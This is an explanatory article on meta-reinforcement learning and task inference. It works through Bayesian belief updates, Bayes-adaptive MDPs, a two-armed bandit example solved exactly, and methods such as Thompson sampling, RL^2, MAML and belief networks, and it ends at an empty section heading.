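# Meta-reinforcement learning and task inference: how agents find out which task and which rewards they face

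## Reinforcement learning, tasks and learning to learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience to act in ways that earn reward, a number that its surroundings return after each action. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many different problems so that it learns quickly when it meets a new one. The agent usually does not know at the start which problem it faces or what earns reward, so it has to find out from what happens when it acts. Researchers call this task inference. Engineers care about it because they want robots and programs that adapt within a few attempts. It also raises the AI safety question of whether an agent that has learned to discover what earns reward comes to reason about reward in a way that an ordinary agent does not.

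### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates these terms with a racing game. The state includes the track as a player would see it on the screen, the car's speed and the time since the start. The actions are steering, changing speed and braking. The reward is 1 for reaching the finish and 0 otherwise, and one race is an episode. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each state.

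Training aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards scaled down. A reward that arrives $t$ steps after the start is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In the racing game, this scaling is the only reason to finish quickly, because with $\gamma = 1$ a slow race would be worth as much as a fast one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a finish after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 and a finish after 200 steps about 0.13.

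A Markov decision process, or MDP, gathers these parts into one object. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, P_0, R, \gamma, T \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $P_0$ is the probability distribution over starting states. $R(s,a)$ is the reward function, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $T$ the length of an episode. The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. An agent trained on a single MDP therefore needs no memory, because a policy that depends only on the present state can achieve the highest expected return.

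Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen does not know what the drawers contain, and two kitchens that look alike from the door may require different actions. A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) models such cases by adding a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and a function $O$ that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives an observation instead of the state. Because one observation may not be enough to act on, the policy has to use the history of what the agent has seen and done, or an adequate summary of it.

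### How reward changes a policy

An example with two slot-machine arms shows how training works and where ordinary training falls short. The safe arm always pays 0.6. With probability 0.3, the risky arm pays 1 on every pull; otherwise, it pays 0 on every pull. The agent has ten pulls. The risky arm's payoff is drawn once, before the first pull, so the example contains two tasks: one in which the risky arm always pays and one in which it never does. Researchers call problems of this kind multi-armed bandits. They are MDPs without state, since no pull changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one.

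In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and a policy-gradient method adjusts its weights in small steps. The agent first acts for a while with its current weights. For each action it took, the method computes which small change in the weights would have made that action more probable. It moves the weights in that direction if the action led to a better return than average, and in the opposite direction if the return was worse. The step is larger when the return is further from the average.

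Suppose a policy is trained only in the task where the risky arm gives a reward of 1 and the safe arm gives 0.6. If it starts by choosing each arm half the time, its average reward is 0.8. The risky arm gives 0.2 more than this average, so the update makes the policy more likely to choose it, and the safe arm gives 0.2 less, so the update makes that choice less likely. After many rounds, the policy pulls the risky arm every time. Training only in the other task with the same method produces a policy that always pulls the safe arm.

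Now suppose training switches at random between the two tasks, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the policy has no memory of its payouts. Averaged over tasks, the risky arm pays 0.3 and the safe arm 0.6, so the updates push the policy towards the safe arm. The trained agent earns 6 over ten pulls in either task. No policy without memory can do better on average, because its input is the same in both tasks.

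In this procedure, the training algorithm uses the reward to update the weights, but the policy does not need to receive it. A reward used to update the weights is called the training reward. If its value also enters the agent's input, it is an observed reward as well. A standard agent, such as the one that always pulls the safe arm, has no memory of past rewards, and its behaviour changes only when training changes its weights.

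### Many tasks and two loops

Training from scratch on each new problem is also slow. In *RL$^2$*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the best Atari-playing agents of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes for each game, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play. The human player had 2 hours of practice. They attributed the gap largely to the agents' lack of a good prior, since people start a new game already knowing a lot about how games and the world work, while the agents had to learn this again each time.

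Meta-RL supplies the prior by training on a family of related tasks, each of which is an MDP. The tasks in a family usually share their states and actions but differ in their reward function, the rules by which states change, or where episodes begin. In the racing game, a designer can create a family by varying how slippery the track is, which changes the effect of braking but not the reward function. In the two-armed example, only the reward from the risky arm varies. The task distribution, $p(\mathcal{M})$, consists of the tasks and their probabilities.

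A trial is the agent's whole time with one task, and it may span several episodes. For example, a maze's layout and target can stay fixed for two episodes, so the agent can use in the second what it found in the first. An agent with a memory keeps what it has stored from one episode to the next and loses it when the trial ends and a new task begins. Usage varies: in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) use "episode" for the whole time with one task and "trial" for a single pull of an arm.

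Meta-reinforcement learning has two loops. The inner loop adapts quickly to one task during a trial. The outer loop runs more slowly, over many trials, and changes the weights so that the inner loop works better. Beck and colleagues write the inner loop as a function $f_\theta$, which takes the experience gathered so far in the trial and returns $\phi$, the part of the policy that adapts to the task. In some designs $\phi$ is a set of weights updated by a few policy-gradient steps. In others it is the contents of a recurrent network's memory, and no weights change during the trial. The outer loop learns the parameters $\theta$, which stay fixed after training.

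The agent gains different kinds of knowledge in the two loops. In Hoppmann and Scholz's family of racing tasks, it gradually learns in the outer loop how to read the screen and how to drive, which helps on every track. In the inner loop, it has to work out how slippery the current track is, afresh in each trial and as early as it can.

The outer loop needs a quantity to maximise. In Beck and colleagues' formulation, with the episodes numbered from 0, it is

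$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})} \left[ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{k=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_k) \;\middle|\; f_\theta, \mathcal{M} \right] \right].$$

Here, $\tau_k$ is the record of states, actions and rewards in episode $k$, and $G(\tau_k)$ is the discounted return in that episode. A trial has $H$ episodes, and the returns from the first $K$ do not count. $\mathcal{D}$ is the record of the whole trial. The inner expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ averages over the possible records, given the task $\mathcal{M}$ and the inner loop $f_\theta$, and the outer expectation averages over tasks drawn from $p(\mathcal{M})$. So $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ is the expected return of an agent with weights $\theta$ on a random task from the family, while or after the agent adapts to that task.

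The choice of $K$ changes how the agent should behave. With $K = 0$, every reward counts from the first step. With a larger $K$, rewards in the first $K$ episodes don't count and only the information the agent gathers there matters, which Beck and colleagues note permits more risk. Each pull in the two-armed example can serve as an episode of one step, so $H = 10$. If $K$ were 1, the agent could try the risky arm on the first pull without losing any reward that counts. In the example $K = 0$, so trying the risky arm means giving up a certain 0.6 on that pull.

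The outer loop of meta-RL needs far more data than ordinary training on one task, because it has to train an entire learning procedure. That procedure is also fitted to its training tasks and may adapt badly to a task from outside their distribution. Beck and colleagues therefore think meta-RL is best suited to settings where the need to adapt comes up often. For example, a maker of robot cooks can do the long training once in simulated kitchens, and each robot then needs little practice in its owner's home.

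### Telling the agent its task, or leaving it to find out

In multi-task reinforcement learning, the agent receives a description of the task, $z$, as an extra input to its policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, so it can train on many tasks without having to infer which one it faces. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu describes the move to meta-RL as a change of interface, in which a small amount of experience in the task, $\mathcal{D}$, replaces the clean description and the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, \mathcal{D})$. The agent has to collect this experience itself, so poor early actions can leave it with nothing useful to condition on.

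In the two-armed example, an agent that knows its task pulls the risky arm ten times when that arm gives rewards and the safe arm ten times otherwise, for an average total reward of $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 6 = 7.2$. The agent without memory gets 6. A meta-RL agent can get an average between these two, because a single pull of the risky arm reveals the task, though in seven cases out of ten that pull gives no reward.

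A description of the task usually makes the problem easier, and one family of meta-RL methods first infers such a description and then acts on it. But Beck and colleagues point out that a bare label, such as "task number 17", carries no information about what to do if it never came up in training, though experience in the new task might still provide some.

The difference between the two settings can be stated exactly in terms of POMDPs. The hidden state of the meta-RL problem is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s_t)$, which consists of the task and the agent's current state within it. The agent observes $(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$, which are its current state, its last action and the reward for that action. Most POMDPs outside meta-RL leave reward out of the observation. Beck and colleagues include it because the agent does not know the reward function, and rewards are evidence about it. A whole trial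 is a single episode of the POMDP, and the task stays fixed and hidden throughout. Within the trial, the best action depends on the history, even if every task in the family is an ordinary MDP that a policy without memory could solve. Duan and colleagues trace this way of treating an unknown MDP to Feldbaum's dual control theory of 1960, in which a controller has to steer both a system and its own estimate of that system.

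### Origins

The idea of a machine that learns how to learn is older than deep learning. In *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, a diploma thesis at Munich, Schmidhuber (1987) proposed that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, dates the first appearance of meta-learning in the literature to 1987. By the time of Thrun and Pratt's *Learning to Learn* (1998), an agent was said to meta-learn if it improved in each new task more rapidly, on average, than it had in past tasks, a definition Wang and colleagues later adopted. The design behind many later agents came from *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, in which Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) used supervised learning to train a recurrent network,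 one that carries a memory from step to step. They trained it on sequences of examples from many different functions, and at each step they gave it the correct answer to the previous example. The trained network could approximate a new quadratic function after only 35 examples. In 2016 Duan and colleagues and, in parallel, Wang and colleagues adapted the design to reinforcement learning. Their networks received the last action and the resulting reward instead of the correct answer, and after training they kept improving within each new task while their weights stayed frozen.

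## The belief over tasks and the best policy given that belief

An agent that adapts with frozen weights has to keep some record of what it has learned about its task. In probability theory, the ideal record is a belief, which assigns a probability to each task the agent might be in. Strictly defined, task inference means updating this belief by Bayes' rule as experience comes in. The belief also determines which policy has the highest expected return. Researchers compare the agents they train with this Bayes-optimal policy.

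### How one observation changes the belief

Let $b_t(\mathcal{M})$ be the probability that the agent gives to task $\mathcal{M}$ at step $t$. At the start of a trial it equals $p(\mathcal{M})$, the task's probability in the task distribution, which serves as the prior. In state $s_t$ the agent takes action $a_t$, receives reward $r_t$ and arrives in state $s_{t+1}$. The new belief is

$$b_{t+1}(\mathcal{M}) = \frac{P_{\mathcal{M}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; p_{\mathcal{M}}(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)\; b_t(\mathcal{M})}{\sum_{\mathcal{M}'} P_{\mathcal{M}'}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; p_{\mathcal{M}'}(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)\; b_t(\mathcal{M}')}.$$

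$P_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the probability of the next state in task $\mathcal{M}$, and $p_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the probability of the reward. The numerator multiplies the old belief in a task by the probability of the outcome in that task, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) uses this rule with rewards that are a fixed function of state and action. Then $p_{\mathcal{M}}$ is either 1 or 0, so a single reward that a task would not have produced rules that task out.

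In the two-armed example, the belief is one number, the probability that the risky arm gives a reward of 1, and it starts at 0.3. If the agent pulls the risky arm and receives 1, the numerator is $0.3 \times 1$ for the task in which the arm gives that reward and $0.7 \times 0$ for the other, so the belief rises to 1. If the agent receives 0, the belief falls to 0. The safe arm gives 0.6 in both tasks, so pulling it doesn't change the belief.

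Most evidence is less decisive. Suppose the risky arm paid 1 on 90% of pulls in the good task and on 20% of pulls in the bad one. A payout would raise the belief in the good task from 0.3 to $0.27/(0.27+0.14) \approx 0.66$, and a miss would lower it to $0.03/(0.03+0.56) \approx 0.05$.

The probability of the agent's own action cancels out of the rule. The agent chose the action using only what it had already seen, so that probability is the same for every task.

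### Why the belief and the current state are enough

The history of a trial grows with every step, but the agent can discard it once it has updated the belief. Suppose two different histories end in the same state with the same belief. For any action, the probability of each next state and reward is an average over tasks weighted by the belief, so it is the same in both cases. The next belief depends only on the current one and the new observation, so the two cases remain alike from then on, and treating them differently cannot increase the expected reward. The state and belief together are therefore a sufficient statistic for the history.

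*Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, which Bellman and Kalaba revised in February 1959, works out an early case in a control problem. At each stage, a random disturbance of 1 or 0 hits the system, and the controller does not know the probability of a 1. The order of past disturbances does not matter, so the counts of ones and zeros contain everything the controller can learn from them about this probability. The controller therefore needs three numbers, the state of the system and the two counts.

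The state alone would not be enough. Li and colleagues point out that even the safety of a physical state can depend on the belief. From a given position, a robot may be able to guarantee that it will avoid an accident if it knows its task, but not if it is still unsure.

### Evidence about rewards and evidence about dynamics

The update rule has one factor for the next state and one for the reward. Each factor provides evidence about the task only if it differs between tasks.

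If all tasks share their reward function, the reward factor is the same for each task and cancels. The agent then learns about its task from the way the state changes. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) treats this case, with an agent that knows the reward function and a history that contains only states and actions. Such an agent can do without rewards after training. Beck and colleagues imagine a maker of robot cooks who fits the training kitchens with expensive sensors that detect scratched counters or water damage, and computes the reward from their readings. The customers' kitchens lack these sensors, but the robot can still adapt there if the kitchens differ only in their dynamics, that is, in how the state responds to its actions.

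If the tasks share their dynamics and differ only in their rewards, as in the two-armed example, the state factor cancels instead. An agent that did not observe its rewards could pull the risky arm ten times and still have a belief of 0.3. To change its belief, it has to observe the reward or something that varies with it.

When tasks differ in both their dynamics and their rewards, evidence about one can also be evidence about the other. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) divides the belief update into two steps. The agent revises its belief after seeing the next state, uses this intermediate belief to predict the reward, and revises it again when the reward arrives. If tasks with slippery floors tend to have more distant goals, a slip is evidence about the reward function before the agent has received any reward. The paper's algorithm cannot use such evidence,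 because it assumes at the start that the unknowns in the dynamics and in the rewards are independent.

Early theory dealt mostly with unknown dynamics, but its founders also recognised that the objective could be unknown. Bellman and Kalaba end their list of further uncertainties with "the criterion function itself", the quantity that the controller should maximise. *Some aspects of adaptive control processes* (Kalaba, 1959) includes a case in which the controller has only partial information about its objective.

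### The Bayes-adaptive process

An agent that can update its belief still needs a way to choose actions, and Feldbaum's idea of dual control supplied one. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) distinguishes adaptive control, which considers only past observations, from dual control, which also takes future ones into account. When uncertain, a dual controller may therefore push a system harder than it otherwise would to learn how the system responds.

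Bellman and Kalaba wrote this as a recurrence over pairs of a physical state and an "information pattern". Duff (2002) studied the same construction in the doctoral thesis *Optimal learning*, under its current name, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Duff called the search for the best learning strategy a sort of meta-problem, because which strategy is best depends on the distribution of environments the agent is likely to meet.

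The construction replaces each state $s$ with a hyperstate $(s, b)$, which consists of the state and the belief. The reward for an action in a hyperstate is the average reward under the belief, $R^+(s,b,a) = \sum_{\mathcal{M}} b(\mathcal{M}) R_{\mathcal{M}}(s,a)$. The probability of each outcome is an average of the same kind,

$$p(s', r \mid s, b, a) = \sum_{\mathcal{M}} b(\mathcal{M})\, P_{\mathcal{M}}(s' \mid s,a)\, p_{\mathcal{M}}(r \mid s,a),$$

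and the outcome fixes the next belief $b'$ through the update rule. Let $V_n(s,b)$ be the highest expected return with $n$ steps left, and let $V_0 = 0$. Then

$$V_n(s,b) = \max_a \left[ R^+(s,b,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',r} p(s', r \mid s,b,a)\, V_{n-1}(s', b') \right].$$

The Bellman equation of the process expresses the value of a hyperstate as the expected reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next hyperstate. A policy that takes the best action in every hyperstate is Bayes-optimal.

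The result is an ordinary MDP whose rules are known, even though the agent does not know its task. The agent's uncertainty about the task becomes randomness in the MDP's transitions. Neither task in the two-armed example is random, but in the Bayes-adaptive process the first pull of the risky arm leads to a belief of 1 with probability 0.3 and to a belief of 0 with probability 0.7. Solving the process requires planning that accounts for what the agent will learn later. Beck and colleagues note that the process has exactly the same objective as meta-RL when every reward counts ($K = 0$).

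Reward appears in the equation both as the quantity to maximise and as evidence that changes $b'$. A reward of zero from the risky arm adds nothing to the return, but after seeing it the agent knows which task it is in.

### The two-armed example solved

There is only one physical state in the example, there is no discounting, and the belief can take just three values. If the agent knows that the risky arm pays, $n$ remaining pulls are worth $n$. If it knows that the arm does not pay, they are worth $0.6n$. At the initial belief of 0.3, the Bellman equation becomes

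$$V_n(0.3) = \max\left[\, 0.6 + V_{n-1}(0.3),\;\; 0.3\,n + 0.7 \times 0.6\,(n-1) \right].$$

The left-hand option is to pull the safe arm and remain uncertain. The right-hand option is to try the risky arm and then use the better arm for the rest of the trial. With $n$ pulls left, the value of the right-hand option simplifies to $0.72n - 0.42$, while pulling the safe arm to the end gives $0.6n$. Trying the risky arm is therefore better when $n$ is above 3.5, so at least four pulls must remain. With three left, it gives 1.74, compared with 1.80 for staying safe. With four left, it gives 2.46, compared with 2.40.

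With ten pulls, trying the risky arm first returns $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 5.4 = 6.78$ on average, and never trying it returns 6.00. Trying it gains 4 in the 30% of trials where the arm pays, which adds 1.2 on average, and loses one safe payout of 0.6 in the other 70%, which subtracts 0.42, for a net gain of 0.78. Each pull of delay before trying the risky arm reduces the average return by 0.12.

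The Bayes-optimal agent still falls 0.42 short of the 7.20 earned by an agent that knows its task. The difference is again the safe payout that the Bayes-optimal agent gives up in seven trials out of ten, and no policy that starts without knowing the task can avoid this loss. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the Bayes-optimal value is generally lower than the value of the optimal policy for the true task.

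### What information is worth

The Bellman equation contains no bonus for learning, so a more accurate belief raises the return only if it leads the agent to better actions later. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) accordingly defines the value of the information an agent has gathered as the return it can expect from its present state with that information, minus the return it could expect from the same state with its initial beliefs.

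Suppose the agent has used its first pull on the risky arm and has nine left. With its initial belief, nine pulls would be worth $0.72 \times 9 - 0.42 = 6.06$. If the first pull gave a reward, they are worth 9, so the information is worth 2.94. If it gave zero, they are worth 5.4, and by this definition the information is worth $-0.66$, because the agent now expects less reward than it did before. The average over both outcomes is $0.3 \times 2.94 - 0.7 \times 0.66 = 0.42$. To get this information, the agent gave up a certain 0.6 for an expected 0.3, a sacrifice of 0.3. The net gain is 0.12, which is also what the agent would lose by delaying the risky pull by one turn. Equally accurate information from the last pull would be worth nothing, because the agent would have no pulls left in which to use it.

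Lidayan and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches television. It may learn a lot, but the information has no value if it cannot help the agent earn a higher return. An agent that searches part of a maze and finds nothing does gain valuable information, since less of the maze remains to search. The distinction matters because engineers often add a bonus for observations that the agent finds hard to predict, which can leave it stuck in front of a "noisy TV" that changes channels at random.

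A Bayes-optimal agent may also stop exploring before it has found the best policy. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a sure reward of 21. Its prior probability that a nearby bush is a better source of food is 10%, and travelling there gives a reward of −5. If the discount factor is high, the Bayes-optimal choice is to check the bush, since the caterpillar can stay there if the food is better and otherwise return to the weed for good. When the discount factor is low enough, it is Bayes-optimal to keep eating the weed, so the caterpillar never finds out whether the bush is better.

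### Why exact solutions are rare

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) lists three obstacles in larger problems. Designers usually do not know which parameters describe the possible reward functions and dynamics. Computing the updated belief is often infeasible. Planning over beliefs is typically infeasible too, even for an agent that has the correct belief.

Planning is the oldest obstacle. In 1996 Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, pointed out that the number of hyperstates to examine grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead, which Bellman had called the problem of the expanding grid. They consider an agent that divides twenty flips between two coins with unknown biases to get as many heads as possible. Each flip has two choices of coin and two outcomes, so there are $4^{20}$ possible histories, or about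 a trillion. Counting heads and tails for each coin reduces these to 1,771 combinations, few enough for a computer to handle easily. But an MDP with only two states and two actions already has four unknown probabilities instead of two, and a grid with 100 squares and four possible moves has 400 state-action pairs to learn about.

Bandits with independent arms are an exception. Duff and Barto explain that one can calculate a number for each arm, called its Gittins index, which depends only on what the agent knows about that arm. Pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal if the aim is to maximise discounted reward.

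When a neural network links the task's hidden parameters to what the agent observes, the belief update becomes infeasible because Bayes' rule requires a sum over all possible parameter values that has no exact formula. A method by You and Kurniawati avoids this by having the network learn features of the data and making only the last, linear step depend on the task. With a suitable prior, the update is exact. Finding the best policy given the belief is still a problem, so they train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, which is also used with learned approximations such as VariBAD.

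### Thompson sampling and other shortcuts

An agent can avoid planning over beliefs by planning for a single task. If it uses certainty equivalence, it replaces each unknown quantity with its average under the belief and acts as if the averages were true. In the two-armed example it always pulls the safe arm, like the agent without memory, and earns 6.00. Duff and Barto quote a warning from 1965 that if a very good policy seems bad at the outset, the agent may never gather the evidence that the policy is good.

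Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one task at random from the belief and follows the best policy for that task. It then updates the belief and draws again. Suppose it draws before every pull in the example. With probability 0.3 it draws the task in which the risky arm pays, pulls that arm and learns the truth. Otherwise it pulls the safe arm and learns nothing. Its expected return $T_n$ with $n$ pulls left, while it is still uncertain, satisfies

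$$T_n = 0.7\,(0.6 + T_{n-1}) + 0.3\,(0.72n - 0.42), \qquad T_0 = 0,$$

which gives $T_{10} \approx 6.52$.

| Policy over ten pulls | Risky arm pays | Risky arm never pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the task from the start | 10.00 | 6.00 | 7.20 |
| Bayes-optimal | 10.00 | 5.40 | 6.78 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.09 | 5.42 | 6.52 |
| Always the safe arm | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Thompson sampling collects 0.26 less reward than the Bayes-optimal policy, nearly all of it because it waits to try the risky arm. When the risky arm gives a reward, the agent pulls the safe arm about 2.3 times on average before trying it, and loses 0.4 on each of those pulls. When the risky arm gives no reward, Thompson sampling does slightly better than the Bayes-optimal policy, because in about 3% of trials it never tries that arm. Thompson sampling also ignores how many pulls remain, so it may first try the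 risky arm on one of the last three, when too few pulls are left for the information to make up for the expected loss from trying it.

The example is favourable to Thompson sampling because the informative arm is also the best arm in one of the tasks. If we add a third arm that gives a reward of 0.5 and turns on a light when the risky arm is rewarding in the current task, Thompson sampling never pulls it, because it is not the best arm in either task, and still earns 6.52. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls it once, at the start, and earns $0.5 + 0.3 \times 9 + 0.7 \times 5.4 = 6.98$. Beck and colleagues attribute this weakness of Thompson sampling to exploring with a policy that always acts as if the task were known.

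Thompson sampling explores less efficiently than a Bayes-optimal agent, as Zintgraf and colleagues show in a small grid where the agent has to find a goal in an unknown square. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares in an efficient order. The Thompson-sampling agent picks one possible square, takes the shortest route there, then picks another, and often crosses squares it has already ruled out. From the second 15-step episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent does as well as an agent that knows where the goal is, whereas the Thompson-sampling agent needs six episodes to reach that level. Thompson sampling is still attractive because planning for one sampled MDP is far easier than planning over beliefs.

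### When the prior is wrong

The Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only relative to its prior. A meta-RL agent's prior is the distribution of its training tasks, so the prior is wrong whenever the tasks the agent faces after training come from a different distribution.

In the two-armed example, trying the risky arm first returns $5.4 + 4.6q$ on average, where $q$ is the true probability that the arm pays. This beats the safe 6.00 when $q$ is above about 0.13. An agent whose prior is 0.9 therefore behaves exactly like one whose prior is 0.3, and loses nothing if the true probability is 0.3. A wrong prior reduces the average return only when it and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. If the prior is 0.3 and the true probability is 0.05, the agent tries the arm and averages 5.63, a loss of 0.37 per trial. If the prior is 0.1 and the true probability is 0.3, the agent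 never tries the arm and loses 0.78 per trial.

The optimistic agent discovers its error the first time it pulls the arm. The pessimistic agent sees only the safe arm's reward of 0.6, which fits both tasks, so it gets no evidence that it is wrong. It repeats the mistake in every trial because it keeps no memory between trials. Lidayan and colleagues interpret some of the extra rewards that engineers add by hand as corrections for such initial beliefs. For instance, a bonus for being near the goal makes up for overly pessimistic estimates of the nearby states.

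Enough evidence can overcome a poor prior if the agent keeps collecting it. In the noisy version of the example, where the risky arm pays on 90% of pulls in the good task and 20% in the bad one, a 1% prior probability of the good task rises to about 95% after five payouts in a row. But no amount of evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, because each update multiplies by the current probability, which stays at zero.

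A prior that leaves out the true task can also make an agent certain of something false. Suppose the agent believes that the risky arm either always pays or never pays, but it actually pays on 90% of pulls. In one trial out of ten, the first pull returns 0. The agent then concludes that the arm never pays and goes back to the safe arm for good, although the risky arm would have earned 50% more on average.

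Control theorists sometimes drop the prior and plan for the worst case. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives an explicit solution for linear systems with a single control input, where an imagined opponent chooses both the disturbances and the system's unknown parameters. The resulting controller still balances exploration against exploitation and switches to certainty equivalence once it has enough data. It needs no probabilities, but the set of possible systems it considers must include the real one. Planning for the worst case can also prevent exploration. In the two-armed example, an agent maximizing its guaranteed return would never try the risky arm, because the safe arm guarantees 6.00 and trying the risky one guarantees only 5.40.

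## How agents are built to infer the task

Exact belief updates are feasible only in small problems, so engineers train neural networks to approximate them. Some designs learn to recognise the task from returns alone. Others use task labels during training or learn by predicting what will happen next. The designs also differ in how much of the belief the policy receives, which affects how well the agent explores.

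### A recurrent network trained on returns alone

RL$^2$, Duan and colleagues' recurrent design from 2016, has no separate part for task inference. At each step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward for that action and a flag that is 1 if the episode has just ended. A recurrent layer combines this input with the hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as the network's memory, to produce a new hidden state. A final layer converts the new hidden state into a probability for each action. The hidden state lasts for one trial.

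An ordinary policy-gradient method trains the network to maximise the total discounted reward over a whole trial. The loss contains nothing about which task the agent is in, but the two-armed example shows how the network can still learn to tell tasks apart. If the agent first pulls the risky arm and gets 0, it earns nothing by staying with that arm and 5.4 by switching to the safe arm for good. If it gets 1, it earns 10 by staying and 6.4 by switching. The updates therefore favour switching after a 0 and staying after a 1. To do both, the network has to keep the result of the first pull in its hidden state, which is the only part of the network that still changes after training.

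Duan and colleagues tested the design on bandits in which each arm's probability of giving a reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL$^2$ collected an average total reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for an approximation to the Gittins index and 76.7 for Thompson sampling. They also tested it on randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. Over ten episodes of 10 steps, RL$^2$ collected 156.2, and the best hand-designed algorithm collected 150.2. They think RL$^2$ did better because it learned to start exploiting sooner, since 100 steps are too few to estimate all the unknown quantities in such an MDP. The comparison somewhat favours RL$^2$, because it was trained for this trial length, while most published bandit algorithms are designed to perform well in the long run.

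Wang and colleagues were more interested in families of tasks with a regular structure, such as bandits whose arms are related. On these tasks, the network can learn a procedure that is biased towards the structure and so needs less experience.

### Adapting by gradient steps

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, adapts by changing the policy's weights. Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, write its two updates as

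$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\pi_\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\pi_{\theta_i'}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_i$ is the negative of the expected return in task $i$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The left-hand update is the inner loop, in which the agent acts in task $i$ with the starting weights $\theta$ and then takes a policy-gradient step to $\theta_i'$. The right-hand update is the outer loop, in which the agent acts again with the adapted weights, and training changes the starting weights so that the adapted policies get higher returns. The starting policy may perform poorly, as long as one or a few gradient steps turn it into a good policy for each task. In a new task after training, the agent collects some experience, takes the gradient steps and continues with the new weights.

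The policy can be a simple network without memory, so it cannot react to the rewards it receives until the update. Suppose a MAML agent in the two-armed example makes five pulls before its first update. If the first pull shows that the risky arm gives no reward, the agent is still just as likely to choose that arm on each of the next four. A recurrent agent can switch arms on the second pull. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods usually explore before the update and exploit after it, which makes them less sample-efficient. MAML also doesn't directly account for the starting policy's need to explore, which later variants such as E-MAML and ProMP address.

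### Learning the belief from task labels

*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes task inference as an attempt to turn meta-RL into the easier multi-task problem, in which the policy receives a description of its task. The designer of the training tasks usually knows which task the agent is in. If a description of that task is available during training, the designer can train a network to predict it from the agent's experience.

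Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, built an agent of this kind from a belief network and a policy. The belief network reads the record of the trial so far, $\tau_{:t}$, and outputs a probability distribution over task descriptions. During training, the program supplies the true description $w$, and the network minimises the average of

$$-\log b_\theta(w \mid \tau_{:t}).$$

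Minimising this loss leads to the Bayesian belief, even though the program never applies Bayes' rule. In the two-armed example, before any pull, the label is "the risky arm pays" in 30% of trials. If the network gives this label probability $b$, its average loss is $-0.3 \log b - 0.7 \log(1-b)$. The loss is 0.69 at $b = 0.5$ and 0.76 at $b = 0.1$, and its minimum is 0.61 at $b = 0.3$, which is the prior. The same argument applies after any sequence of events. The best prediction is the proportion of training trials with that sequence that came from each task, and a flexible enough network with enough data comes close to it.

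The belief network can also learn from trials generated by older versions of the policy, because the Bayesian belief depends only on the record of a trial, not on which policy produced it. Humplik and colleagues prevent the policy's loss from changing the belief network, so that the two losses do not interfere. They give the policy the values in the belief network's second-to-last layer, which contain more information than its final output. Giving the policy a sample from the belief worked less well in early experiments. The agent doesn't need task labels after training.

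Their hardest test, Numpad, places a rolling robot on a three-by-three grid, where it has to visit tiles in an unknown order. A tile lights up if the robot steps on it at the right point in the sequence, and all the lights go out if it makes a mistake. The robot earns a reward each time it gets further through the sequence than before. It therefore has to remember both its successes and its failed attempts, some from more than 100 steps earlier. The trained belief reflects the rules of the game. Once the robot has found the first two tiles of a four-tile sequence, the network concentrates its probability for the third on neighbours of the second. The agent with a belief network did better than both a recurrent agent trained without labels and one that used the same network for label prediction and the policy.

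### Sampling one task at a time

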